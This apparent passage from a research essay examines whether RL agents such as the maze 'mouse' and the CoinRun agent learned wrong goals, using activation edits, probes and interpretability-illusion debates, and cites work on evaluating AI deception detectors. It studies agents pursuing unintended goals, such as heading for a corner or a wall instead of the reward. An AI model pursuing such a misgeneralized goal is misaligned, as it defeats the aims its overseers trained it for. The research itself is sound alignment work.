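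However, the errors are not random. In the mazes selected for a high total, moving up always led to either the cheese or the corner. So the network seems able to find a route through unfamiliar mazes, at least when the route goes to the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used similar evidence to argue that their own agents had learned a wrong goal. They checked that the agents did well in mazes where the cheese was in its usual corner, then measured how well the agents reached that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents that often missed the cheese could still reach the corner. This rules out general incompetence, but the agents may still have been less able to find cheese in other places, because training gave them far more practice at finding the usual corner.

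Trim and Grayston also tested whether the corner is just a stop on the way to the cheese. They put the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese at the bottom left. If the corner were only a stop, the mouse should then have headed for the cheese. It moved down with a probability of about 51%, and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of under 10%. This counts against that explanation, but a mouse that can't detect cheese so far away would also fail to head for it.

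In another of Trim and Grayston's mazes, the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top-right boundary, and it moved away from the cheese. They made a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the picture influences the network's output. If the cheese influenced the output strongly, poor sight would be a bad explanation for the mouse moving away from it. But they describe the response to the cheese first as high and then as minimal, so we can conclude little from this example.

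In another test, with the cheese removed from a maze, the mouse could go up or left, and left was a step closer to the corner. It chose left with a probability of 96%. This is only one maze, but the result is evidence against a simple habit of moving up. It suggests that the route to the corner can override the direction that usually worked in training.

A better way to separate the two meanings of channel 121 would be to change the cheese signal earlier in the network and see whether channel 121 follows. The test needs a large maze with the mouse at the decision square, where up leads to the corner, right leads to the cheese and channel 121 is high. The experimenter could gradually strengthen the mark that channel 55, in the middle of the network, makes at the cheese's location, without moving it, and record channels 121 and 73 at each strength. If channel 121 falls and channel 73 rises,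 the network can find the route to the cheese once the signal is strong enough. The original failure would then be due to weak detection or to a stronger pull from the corner. If nothing changes at any reasonable strength, bad route-finding becomes more likely, though a very strong pull from the corner could have the same effect. Moving the mark to various squares would also show where channel 121 stops giving the right direction. The July 2023 study recorded channel 121 only with real cheese, and Mini and colleagues report only how their edits affected the mouse's moves.

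Taufeeque and colleagues' work on Sokoban shows what a full answer could look like. In their network, an activation in a planning channel means that a box on that square will move in the channel's direction. They found that some weights start a path next to each box and each target, others extend it square by square, and negative values at walls stop it. They also tested this interpretation by editing the channels to make the agent take a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the channels that record box movements and in 53.2% for those that record the agent's own movements. The second figure is lower partly because the agent's channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box. For the mouse, the equivalent would be to trace a high value in channel 121 back through the network and see whether the path starts at the cheese or at the corner. This may be harder, because the Sokoban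 network has memory and builds its plan over repeated passes, while the mouse's network has only one pass.

The Sokoban researchers also fixed a failure of skill without changing their agent's goal. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. If researchers found similar weights in the mouse's network, they could strengthen them and see whether the mouse then reaches cheese that is farther away. It should if it had only lacked the ability to plan long routes.

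### How directly the mouse goes to a chosen square

Retargeting gives more direct evidence of what the mouse is able to do. If the experimenter puts a false cheese signal on some square and the mouse walks straight there, the network can find that route. Mini and colleagues measured this with a score they call the normalized path probability. For a route of n steps, where πᵢ is the probability that the policy gives to the correct move at step i, the score is the geometric mean of those probabilities:

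P_path = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the target is three steps away and the policy gives the correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product, 0.216, is the chance that the mouse goes straight to the target. The score is the cube root of that product, 0.6, which is the same as if each step had a probability of 0.6. Taking the root makes short and long routes comparable, since otherwise every distant square would get a tiny score.

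However, a high score on a long route can hide a strong preference for the other branch at the fork. On a 20-step route, for example, the mouse might give the correct move a probability of 0.99 at every step except the fork, where it gives it 0.05. It would then go straight to the target only about 4% of the time, but the score would be 0.85.

Mini and colleagues took 100 mazes, removed the cheese, placed the false signal on each open square in turn, and calculated that square's score. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven cheese-tracking channels. The gain is larger than it looks because these scores aren't success rates. On a 20-step route, a direct trip is about four times as likely with a score of 0.695 as with 0.647.

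They then put real cheese on each square in turn, without any edit. Their maps of the scores show that real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than any of the edits. They infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. The edits may also imitate cheese poorly, since a position in the 16 by 16 grid doesn't line up exactly with a maze square. Either way, if the mouse goes to real cheese on a square but not to a false signal there, the failure is due to the edit rather than the mouse's route-finding.

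On the maps, the score is highest on the route from the start to the top-right corner and falls with the target's distance from that route. It averages about 0.9 on the route and below 0.3 at 25 steps away. The unedited mouse is also less likely to visit squares far from the route, so Mini and colleagues divided the edited score by the unedited one. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, which means that the signal attracts the mouse somewhat even towards targets it seldom reaches.

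Retargeting also gets harder as mazes get larger, although in their first post Mini and colleagues thought that one large maze allowed better retargeting than smaller ones. Larger mazes have more squares far from the route to the corner, which would lower the average even if nearby squares were just as easy to reach.

### Weak ability or weak inclination

In a maze without loops, a target square's distance from the corner route is the number of steps to it from the decision square. The decline therefore resembles the behavioural finding that a longer path from the decision square to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to get it. But in the retargeting experiment, the experimenter writes in the signal at the same strength wherever the target is, so poor detection in the first half of the network can't explain the decline. It must come from how the later layers use the signal. They may be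 unable to find long routes, or they may favour the corner.

The shape of the decline doesn't help much to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the mouse can find any route but is reluctant to leave the way to the corner. It gives the correct move a probability of 0.9 on each of 10 steps along the corner route, and 0.3 on every step after leaving it. A target on the corner route scores 0.9, a target 10 steps off it scores 0.52, and one 30 steps off it scores about 0.39. The score falls smoothly even though the mouse is no less willing or able at the thirtieth step than at the first. A mouse whose route-finding gets worse with distance would produce a similar curve. The probabilities of the separate moves would be more useful than their geometric mean, because the policy chooses again on every square. If the correct move has a low probability mainly at the fork and a high one from there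 to the target, the problem is probably reluctance to leave the corner route. If the mouse also makes mistakes farther along, where the only way to the corner is back, its route-finding is more likely to be at fault.

Direction seems to matter as well as distance. When a reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to the top-left and bottom-right corners of the largest mazes, the reply was a rough guess of 50% and 14%. The rules for generating mazes treat these two corners alike, since each is a mirror image of the other across the line from the start to the top right. Longer or more winding routes therefore can't explain the difference. If the guess is about right, this network happened to learn an asymmetry in training. It could be worse at finding routes down and to the right, or more reluctant to take them.

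*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that follow spoken or written directions through buildings, describes a procedure that could help. When an agent fails, a program looks for its mistakes, replaces one with the correct output and lets the agent carry on. If the agent now succeeds, that mistake caused the failure. With the mouse, the experimenter would force the correct first step at the fork and then let the mouse move on its own. If it goes on to reach the cheese, it can follow the rest of the route, and its original failure came from its choice at the fork. Turning back wouldn't show that the mouse lacks the ability, because the corner may still attract it more.

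Mini and colleagues show a maze in which the mouse heads for the top-right corner when it is only three squares above the cheese. A route that short is very unlikely to be too difficult for a network that finds its way through whole mazes. Unless the network fails to detect the cheese at close range, the mouse in this maze is better described as preferring the corner than as failing to find the way. A single run of the network would show whether channel 55 marks the cheese there.

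## Does a successful edit show how the network normally works?

An experimenter can often draw the mouse to a chosen square by raising one activation in channel 55. This doesn't show that the network uses that activation to steer the mouse when nobody edits it, because the edit could move the mouse by a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to much of the research on how language models work inside. They sort claims about a network into three levels taken from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The lowest level covers associations, such as channel 55 being positive where the cheese is. The middle level covers the effects of interventions, such as raising an activation in channel 55 and drawing the mouse to a new square. The top level covers what would have happened in a particular case, such as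 that the mouse would have missed the cheese in this maze if channel 55 hadn't marked it. Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim on a higher one.

One of their case studies is about steering a language model by adding a vector v to its activations h with strength α:

h′ = h + α × v

If the model becomes more polite as α grows, v gives control over politeness. That isn't enough to conclude, as people often do, that the model represents politeness along v, meaning that it computes this quantity itself and uses it to choose its words. The vector may mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. It is also unlikely to be the only vector that works. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models and five traits, and found that vectors pointing in quite different directions had equivalent effects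 on behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues would be more willing to call v a variable of the model if it worked on new kinds of input, had a specific effect and combined predictably with other edits. The cheese vector does fairly well by these standards. It works in other mazes where the cheese is in the same place, and it sometimes combines with the top-right vector without interference.

In another case study, Joshi and colleagues distinguish sufficiency from necessity. If editing one component changes the behaviour, that component is sufficient to change it, but others may be too. The component is necessary only if the behaviour would have failed without it. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the top level and consider it hard to establish, because one has to specify what stays fixed in the imagined case. This seems less difficult for the mouse, since an experimenter can rerun the network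 on the same picture with only one channel changed. Mini and colleagues did this by setting channel 55 to zero, and the mouse became only slightly less inclined to go for the cheese. Setting the channel to +5.5 is often sufficient to attract the mouse, but the channel is far from necessary.

### A direction that works by accident

In 2023 a dispute began over whether an edit can change behaviour exactly as expected and still be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show how this can happen. It takes a number x, computes three activations (x, 0, x), and adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x, so the network copies its input.

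Suppose the input is 1, so that the activations are h = (1, 0, 1), and the experimenter wants to copy something over from a run with input 5, where they are h′ = (5, 0, 5). To copy along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter moves h along v until it matches h′ in that direction and leaves the rest alone:

h_new = h + (v · (h′ − h)) v

| What the experimenter copies | Edited activations | Output |
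|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First activation | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second activation | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third activation | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Equal mix of all three | (3.67, 2.67, 3.67) | 9 |
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The third activation carries the input to the output, so copying it works. Surprisingly, copying along an equal mix of the first two also works. The first activation differs between the two runs but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is always 0 in unedited runs. Copying along the mix uses the difference in the first to change the second to 2. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores its input in this mix.

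Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report a real case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something to somebody, and it has to fill in "Mary" as the recipient. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying activations along it has the desired effect on the output. They tried it both inside the MLP (multilayer perceptron) in layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, and in the running total to which every component adds its results. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each edit removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

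| What they copied | Inside the MLP of layer 8 | Running total after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the direction is the part that can't affect later computation, like the first activation in the tiny network. For the running total, this is an approximation that includes only the components most important to the task. Inside the MLP, the edit depends heavily on the disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The trained direction in the running total holds up, so Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method altogether.

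In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as reflecting how networks spread information over many activations. They also show that the tiny network's third activation, which everyone agrees is the right answer, fails the test of removing the disconnected part too. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along the second piece gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

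This counterexample depends on scaling. The piece (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1, and stretching it to length 1, as the copying formula requires, makes the output 5 again. This removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say stretching would make it larger. However, the mix of the first two activations then passes the test too, because the part of it that affects the output points in the same direction as the stretched piece. Without stretching, both fail. The test therefore can't separate the right answer from the supposed illusion in this network, and Makelov and colleagues themselves say the distinction is artificial there.

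The two sides also interpret the GPT-2 figures differently. The edit inside the MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. They point out that an edit can remove half of a preference by lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, which changes nothing in practice. But in GPT-2 the odds initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured on a logarithmic scale, lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one component even if it rarely changes the answer.

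The best evidence for an illusion comes from a further experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction there, with an even stronger effect. If a direction can work in a component that has learned nothing, finding one that works in the trained MLP doesn't show what the MLP learned. Wu and colleagues have a better case against a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

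This problem is less of a concern for the cheese vector. Nobody trained it to have an effect, and subtracting it at the starting square gives exactly the activations the network would have in the same maze without cheese.

### When a part does more than the whole

In the tiny network, copying along the equal mix of all three activations changes the output from 1 to 9, twice the change from copying everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. If one part changes the output by 8 and the whole by 4, the remaining parts must change it by −4. Copying along the equal mix has a larger effect because it leaves out the parts that would have lowered the output, so it would be odd to conclude that this direction carries the input better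 than the whole network does.

This happens in practice because distributed alignment search usually rewards a direction for having a larger effect. On a film-review task in one small language model, the trained direction changed the output three times as much as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They propose using the effect of copying the whole state as the standard for comparison, since copying involves no training.

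The natural comparison for retargeting is real cheese on the target square. Real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than any of Mini and colleagues' edits, even though they chose +5.5 by trying different values, which could have inflated the effect. This suggests that the high value makes up for a signal that is incomplete in other ways.

### What counts as a normal value

An edit can also succeed by switching on a part of the network that is silent in ordinary use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of edit all produce activations outside the network's natural range. This may be harmless if the later layers ignore the unusual part. To show how it can do harm, they built a small network that puts inputs in class A if any of three units is active and in class B otherwise.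 They subtracted the average activations for B from the average for A and added the difference to two B examples. The network then put both in class A, one through a unit that also responds to a natural A example and the other only through a unit that is silent for every natural example. An experimenter looking only at the outputs would not see this difference.

As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activations back to the nearest mixture of natural A examples, which removes the misleading success in their network. But this doesn't guarantee that the resulting activations are natural, because a mixture of natural examples can itself be unnatural. For instance, the point halfway between their two natural A examples also comes out as B.

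Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found the same problem in a language model answering questions about days of the week. The activations for the seven days lie in order on a loop. Adding a multiple of a fixed vector moves the activations in a straight line across the middle of the loop, and the model's answer jumps between days that aren't next to each other. When the researchers moved the activations around the loop instead, the answer went through the days in between. For a similar task about people's ages, distances along the curve of activations had a correlation of 0.999 with differences in the model's answers, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

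A check on normal values therefore has to cover combinations of activations. Mini and colleagues' resampling experiments, for example, use only numbers that the network computed, but they combine eleven channels from one maze with 117 from another. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates in this way will eventually produce an unnatural state for almost any shape that the natural states form. If they form a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural states, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc.

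An edit can suggest a false explanation even when it produces natural combinations of activations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly uses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but isn't connected to anything later in the model. An experimenter can combine this unit with the direction that controls the verb, then copy the activation along the combined direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if the model chose its verbs by gender. The edited values along the verb direction need not look unusual, because the model uses that direction all the time, whereas Makelov and colleagues' example relied on an activation that is always 0 in normal use.

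Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a faithful explanation must pass intervention tests, but that passing them isn't enough. In the imagined case, ordinary behaviour reveals the error, because changing "man" to "woman" in the sentence itself doesn't change the verb. The cheese-tracking channels don't have this weakness, because moving the real cheese often changes where the mouse goes.

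### Two ways to redirect a key collector

Unusual and normal activation values can be compared within one network, the agent that collects keys in the game Heist. The agent normally prefers the blue key, but shifting a whole layer's activations by a constant could send it to the green key almost every time, or to the red key about half the time. These were the best results from testing many constants, and the researchers say it is hard to predict which constant will select which object. With constants near either end of the range tested, the agent more often collected nothing.

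The researchers first looked for channels devoted to each object. They ran the agent along one route several times, changing only the object at the end. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. Their averages rose and fell together over the run, with a correlation of 0.931 in the last convolutional layer. They propose that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around it jump to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 at the end.

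This would explain why raising every activation makes the agent act as if it already had the blue key. But lowering them should then resemble the start of a game, when the agent goes for the blue key. Instead it goes for the red key, and the researchers say they are uncertain why. The natural rise also occurs only around the object just collected, whereas adding the constant raises every position in every channel. The researchers acknowledge that this takes the network outside its normal range. Most of their successful attempts to redirect the agent by changing one position in one channel did too, because they needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

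They then set the activations in chosen parts of the maze to zero, which is close to the activations' normal value after the agent has collected an object there. In a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm, this redirected the agent to an unedited arm every time. When the researchers shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent still avoided whichever arm they had edited. The edit therefore seems to remove a marker for a location rather than an attraction to a particular key. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough, and leaving out one of them reduced success by up to 25%.

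This edit is much better evidence of how the network normally works than the added constant. The value is normal, the researchers learned its meaning by watching unedited games, and removing a place's mark makes the agent stop going there. The combination of values can still be unusual. In one example, the researchers set every arm except the green key's to zero, three in all, so the gem's arm looked finished while a key remained. No real game produces that combination, because the gem always comes last. Setting one arm to zero at a time would stay closer to normal play, particularly with the blue key's arm.

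### Editing a plan

The marks in Heist and in the mouse's channel 55 represent places. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for something closer to a decision. Their agent plays Sokoban on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes and four targets. Like the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, it has memory and makes several passes over the board before each move. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never".

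A probe might compute the agent's future moves itself instead of reading them from the network, so the researchers trained other probes on the board alone, and these did far worse. They also made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. During the wait, the original probes' predictions of the agent's later moves became more accurate, although the board had not changed. Individual examples suggest that the agent extends routes forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, and replaces a route that turns out to be blocked.

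For the edits, they designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. They made 25 levels of each of two types and turned and mirrored them to get 200. Normally the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken that step. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

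| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeed surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route spoils it and leaves the long one as the best remaining option. Success rates also vary greatly between the five random probes, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route, so an experimenter who tried only one could easily have got the wrong impression. Compared with this baseline, the edits to the box's route are only modestly impressive in layer 1 but very convincing in layer 3.

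In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, the probes read a new, connected route after the edit but before the agent has travelled it. So the edit seems to change the plan and not just the next move. They also tested the agent every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes could read its future moves, the more extra levels it solved when it had time to wait. This correlation is weaker evidence, because many abilities improve together during training.

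Evidence of a plan is stronger than evidence of a location in two ways. A network could register where the cheese is and never use the information. But if a planned route improves while the agent waits, and the agent follows the edited route when someone changes it, that is hard to explain unless the network uses the route to choose moves. A plan also gives a prediction for each square, so there are more chances to catch a mistaken interpretation.

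A plan is weaker evidence of a goal, though. The edited agent still pushes every box onto a target, so the edit changed only how it gets them there. The probes were trained on what the agent went on to do, so they would detect a route to a wrong target as readily as a route to the right one. A plan would be more useful for deciding whether the mouse lacks the skill to reach the cheese. If the mouse's network contained a complete route to the cheese and the mouse went to the corner anyway, poor route-finding would be a bad explanation.

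### Controls for an edit

For the mouse, the obvious first step is to repeat the channel 55 edit at about 0.6, the value real cheese produces, instead of 5.5. Success would be good evidence that the network uses the channel this way, but failure would be harder to interpret because ten other channels would still mark the real cheese. A fairer test would copy all eleven cheese-tracking channels from a maze with the cheese on the target square, and compare the result with what happens when real cheese is there.

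A random control should match the real edit in size, place and duration. Noise across a whole layer is too disruptive to be a fair comparison for an edit to one position. A closer control for the retargeting edit would put +5.5 at the same position in other channels. The Sokoban results suggest trying many such edits and reporting how much their success rates vary, since an average success rate of 30% can hide a few random edits that nearly always work.

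The agent should also keep its skills after the edit. A mouse that walks straight to the target has used its ability to find a route, whereas one that blunders around the maze before reaching it has only stopped doing what it did before. The Sokoban study counted an agent that took the long route as a success only if it also solved the level. But preserved skill alone can't show that an edit is faithful, because Makelov and colleagues' misleading edit in the tiny network also produces a sensible output.

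An edit is better evidence of how the network normally works if its effect is specific. Hilton and colleagues' edit to the CoinRun agent made it collide with buzzsaws about 34 times as often and left its other failures almost unchanged. In the maze, an edit to the cheese signal shouldn't change the mouse's route to the corner when there is no cheese, or its response to other objects. If it changes either, the edited activations probably carry something besides the cheese's location.

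Testing whether the network needs a signal takes a separate experiment, in which the experimenter removes the signal and leaves everything else unchanged. The result can be hard to interpret because, as Makelov and colleagues note, some components are inactive on a task until an edit disables another component, and then take over its function. A mouse that still finds the cheese without channel 55 may have been relying on channel 55 before the edit. Removing channels in groups helps. An experimenter could replace the activations of all eleven cheese-tracking channels with those from the same maze without cheese, and count how often the mouse still makes a detour for the cheese. Those detours would have to depend on activity in the other 117 channels.

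## How can the two kinds of test be combined?

One way to combine the tests is to look inside the network for signs of the agent's goal, then build an environment in which an agent with that goal would behave distinctively. Langosco and colleagues did this with their CoinRun agent, and the two tests gave conflicting results.

### The wall at the end of the level

During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The network has two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each move, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, called the value. The training algorithm makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated.

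Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's value estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The average was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated how sensitive the estimate was to each part of the image, and the wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

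Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent wants to get to it. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The researchers conclude that the actor's goal is to move right, the critic's is to reach the wall, and neither's is to get the coin.

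The disagreement is less surprising given that the critic's value is a forecast of reward. It was high at the wall because reward had always arrived there. After training, the program picks moves from the actor's probabilities and doesn't use the critic, so the value can't steer the agent, even if it looks like a goal.

The same mistake is possible with other internal quantities. Turner's diagram of the maze network shows the actor and the critic as separate final layers that share everything below them. An activation in the shared part could clearly mark a place but affect only the critic's output. To call an internal quantity the agent's goal, we need evidence that the agent's moves depend on it.

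The behavioural test has a gap too, because the agent may have been heading for the wall, overshot it and not known how to return. No training level continued beyond the wall, and an agent that starts on the left and finishes on the right gets little practice at turning back. Levels in which the route to the end briefly leads left would show whether the agent can turn round.

The CoinRun result also limits how well the mouse's value estimate could show that the network detects cheese that isn't there. The CoinRun critic didn't respond to a real coin, so the experimenter would first have to check that the mouse's estimate rises near real cheese in the same place. Even then, a rise would only be evidence about what the network detects and expects, not about what the mouse pursues.

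### Scoring moves against a decoded map

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. If we know that a dog wants food and see it trot to the bedroom, we can guess that it believes there is food there. We are often unsure of both an AI system's beliefs and its goals, so its actions fit many combinations of the two. Reading the beliefs from the network's activations would remove one unknown.

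Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave the model a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and the model's own position. They told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing, chose one move, received the updated grid and chose again. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes without loops. The researchers made ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

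Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. The mouse would almost certainly fail this test, because in training it always ran from the bottom left towards the top right.

The researchers then trained probes to decode the model's representation of the grid from its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. A probe receives these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicts what is on that square. Repeating this for every square gives a complete map. A small neural network probe got about 70% of squares right. On 11 by 11 grids it got 75.7% right, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe.

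The maps are blurry, often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal, and the probe is least accurate on walls. But its top prediction for the position of the goal or the agent is on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

For each step of a run, Arghal and colleagues reduced the decoded map to the most likely square for the agent and the most likely square for the goal, then worked out which moves would start a shortest route between them. They checked the agent's move against both this map and the true grid. Suppose the goal is directly to the right of the agent, but the decoded map shows it directly above, and the agent moves up. The move is wrong in the true grid but right in the decoded map, so the agent may be pursuing the goal with a mistaken idea of where the goal is. If the map shows the goal in the correct place and the agent still moves up, a mistaken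 idea of the goal's location can't explain the move.

| Grids | Moves right in true grid | Moves right in decoded grid | Share of wrong moves that are right in decoded grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Wall density 0 | 100% | 94.6% | No wrong moves |
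| Wall density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Wall density 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| Wall density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Wall density 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Wall density 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were right in the decoded one. The share ranged from 37.4% in mazes without loops to 88.4% in grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures come from inaccurate or fuzzy pictures of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

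Some of the other 42.1% of wrong moves may come from bad planning rather than weak pursuit, since an agent that knows where the goal is and wants to reach it can still plan a bad route. This probably happens most in mazes, where the decoded map explains the fewest mistakes. Telling the two causes apart requires a separate measure of ability, such as the one in Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness score.

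Reading the model's plans might also help, but they are too hard to decode to check individual wrong moves. The researchers trained another decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Its best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from after it. It got the first five moves all right at most 7.3% of the time. The researchers compare these figures with random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for one move and about 0.1% for five. This is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares, so guessing that the model will keep going the same way would easily beat it.

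The key in a different experiment is a better candidate for a competing goal. The researchers put a key in some grids that had no door for it to open. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. If the decoded map showed the goal in the right place during those detours, a mistaken belief about the goal's position would be a poor explanation for them. However, the researchers report scores for the decoded maps only on ordinary grids.

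### When the map is wrong

The researchers trained the probe to reproduce the true grid, because they had no labels for what the model believes. When the decoded grid is wrong, the model may represent the grid incorrectly, or the probe may have misread a correct representation.

Probe errors can make mistaken beliefs look more common than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always represents the grid correctly but makes 200 wrong moves because it plans badly. The probe misplaces the goal on 40% of those moves, and in half of those cases the wrong move happens to suit the probe's incorrect map. The method would then attribute 200 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 40 of the wrong moves, or 20%, to mistaken beliefs, when the true number is zero.

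Lucky matches are most likely in open grids, where two moves often both start a shortest route. If the goal is up and to the right, for instance, both "up" and "right" are correct. The highest figures in the table, 88.4% and 82.4%, do come from grids with few walls. The 88.4% is also based on relatively few mistakes, since only 5.5% of moves in those grids were wrong.

Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse figure, which is the share of the moves that were wrong in the decoded grid but right in the true one. Of the moves that were wrong in the decoded grid, 86.6% were right in the true grid when the grids were 7 by 7, and 61.1% when they were 15 by 15. They interpret the decline as a sign that the model's picture of the grid becomes less certain in larger grids.

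Taken together, the two figures make the maps look less reliable. Of every 1,000 moves on 7 by 7 grids, about 13 were right only in the decoded grid and about 86 were right only in the true one. If the maps accurately recorded what the model believed, and the model acted on its beliefs, the first number should have been the larger. Most of the disagreement on the smallest grids is therefore probably due to errors in the probe. On 15 by 15 grids the numbers are about 128 and 131, so mistaken beliefs are more plausible there, but the decoded map still explains the moves no better than the true grid.

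Probe error can also hide mistaken beliefs. If the model represents the goal in the wrong square but the probe places it in the right one, a move that makes sense given the model's belief looks wrong in both grids. The true share of mistakes due to false beliefs could therefore be higher or lower than 57.9%.

The researchers tried to allow for the blur by accepting several candidate positions for the agent and the goal. With 3, 5 or 10 candidates, the model's moves fitted the decoded maps better than the true grid. But accepting more positions makes more moves count as right, whatever the model believes. A fair control would accept the same number of random squares close to the true positions. A control for the 57.9% would score each wrong move against a map decoded from a different step. If these mismatched maps fitted 40% of the wrong moves, only the difference between 40% and 57.9% would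 be evidence of mistaken beliefs.

### Does the model use the map?

A probe might be able to read a map that the model doesn't use to choose moves. To test this, Arghal and colleagues used patching (another name for resampling). They made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no correct move in common. They kept only pairs in which the model chose correctly in both grids, then copied activations from one run into the other at four places: the whole grid text, only the squares that differed, the point just before the reasoning, and the point just after it.

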